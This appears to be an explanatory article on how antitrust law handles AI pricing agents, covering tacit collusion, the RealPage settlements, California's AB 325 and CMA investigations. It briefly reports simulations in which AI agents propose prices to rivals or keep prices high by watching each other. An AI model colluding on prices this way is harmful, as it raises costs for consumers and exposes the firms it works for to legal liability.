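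In Goodwin's *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, a podcast from a US law firm, the antitrust lawyer Arman Oruc uses petrol stations to illustrate the line between legal and illegal pricing. If one station charges $5.50 a gallon and the station across the street copies it, both are within the law. If one calls the other to ask whether it will stick to $5.50, they have broken the law. This distinction is practical because sellers can't avoid seeing each other's prices, and a ban on responding to them would also ban price cuts made to win customers. A court would also have to tell each firm what to charge instead.

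Two independent agents that watch each other's prices and keep them high may therefore escape the law. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so the forced-cut audit could expose a pattern of punishment without proving an offence.

A message that proposes prices is different. In the vending-machine simulation, one agent suggested charging $2.50 for standard items. If a competitor's agent had accepted, the exchange would have looked much like the telephone call between petrol stations. The firms might say they never told their agents to do it, but according to the National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets*, the CMA's established position is that the cartel prohibition still applies to algorithmic systems. In its consumer protection guidance, the CMA (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Oruc is less sure how anyone will monitor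 or enforce the rules when competing companies' agents talk to each other.

Investigators may also be unable to read the messages. Adevărul's *Cum poate inteligența artificială să mențină prețurile ridicate* reports that two Romanian lawyers, Cătălin Suliman and Germin Petcu, suggest cutting the link between the agents to see whether prices fall. They would treat a fall as a relevant clue, but not as proof of an agreement. They also think even a single exchange of information could matter if it later influenced the firms' behaviour.

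### RealPage and shared pricing tools

So far, prominent cases have concerned tools that competitors share. RealPage sold software that recommended rents to landlords, and the US government alleged that landlords' confidential data let them compete less. The Justice Department announced a settlement on November 24, 2025 (Rico, 2025). According to ProPublica, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that bases its recommendations on nonpublic, competitively sensitive data shared among landlords, and to stop collecting such data through market surveys.

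Landlords in the case also settled. A judge approved the agreement with Greystar on March 2, 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). On July 1, Mealey's reported that a final judgment had been entered as to LivCor (2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*). A later Department of Justice document refers to RealPage's own judgment as "entered", but lawyers can draft that wording before a judge signs.

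The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) treats property-specific data as sensitive if someone could reasonably use it to work out supply, demand or prices at a property. The Department of Justice counts an asking price as public if the landlord gives it to anyone who reasonably presents themselves as a prospective renter. An agent that only reads rivals' public listings would probably comply with the remedy in these documents, even if every landlord's agent did the same and rents stayed high. The two GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment likewise saw only each other's prices.

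European authorities are examining shared tools too. On March 2, 2026, the CMA announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing.

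### California's AB 325 and New York's rent law

The California Legislature's *AB 325*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, amended the state's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, to cover pricing algorithms in every industry. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", which Troutman Pepper Locke describes as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract or conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another business to adopt the algorithm's recommended price.

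Two competitors that run the same language model on each other's prices might fit the definition, but they would break the law only if they conspired or coerced someone. Paul, Weiss quotes a statement that businesses using their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected".

The larger change may be procedural, because a complaint under the Cartwright Act now needs only facts that make a conspiracy plausible. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it doesn't have to allege facts tending to exclude independent action. This could let more plaintiffs reach the stage where they can demand prompts and message logs, but it could also make firms defend cases in which their agents merely reacted to the same market. A companion law, SB 763, raises the penalties, as Pillsbury explains.

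New York's law, A1417B, is narrower. The Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* contrasts California's general approach with laws about algorithmic recommendations for residential property, and gives A1417B as an example.

### Are new rules needed?

Supporters of new rules argue that algorithms can do what cartels do and leave less evidence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called algorithmic price-fixing harder to detect than older forms, and even harder to prove in court. Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry's office (2025) said AB 325 would close loopholes. Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose their pricing prompts and to test different wordings in simulations before deployment. They also want regulators to clarify when similar prompts create liability, with safe harbours for truly independent decisions. Firms otherwise lack a reason to use domination-avoiding programs,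 and a safe harbour could also give them one.

One argument for relying on existing law is that enforcers have already used it against pricing software. The Department of Justice sued RealPage under the Sherman Act, which dates from 1890. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had used pricing software to carry out an ordinary cartel agreement not to undercut each other. Even AB 325 may not prohibit much that was legal before. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) said that the bill "clarifies" existing law, and an article on Mondaq notes that the final version may not expand what counts as a violation.

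Broader rules could also cause harm. A ban on high parallel prices would need a reliable estimate of the competitive price, which researchers can calculate in a simulated market but authorities usually can't observe. The ban could punish firms whose costs had all risen together. The CMA says research on algorithmic collusion has reached no overall consensus.

US guidance is unsettled. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia asked for case-by-case analysis instead of fixed categories and said common pricing algorithms need attention. The agencies were still revising the guidelines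 in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). According to *Algorithmic Pricing*, by Berger, Kavanagh and colleagues, it is also unresolved when algorithmic pricing becomes unlawful coordination.

Existing law is strongest where agents exchange messages or share confidential data, and new offences there would do little more than make proof easier. The law has a gap in markets where independent agents keep prices high using only public information. In the UK, the CMA may already be able to remedy this coordination through a market investigation, without establishing whether the firms reached any understanding. This suits satisficing agents better than a new offence would, because the CMA can change the conditions that keep prices high without deciding whether a profit target amounts to collusion.
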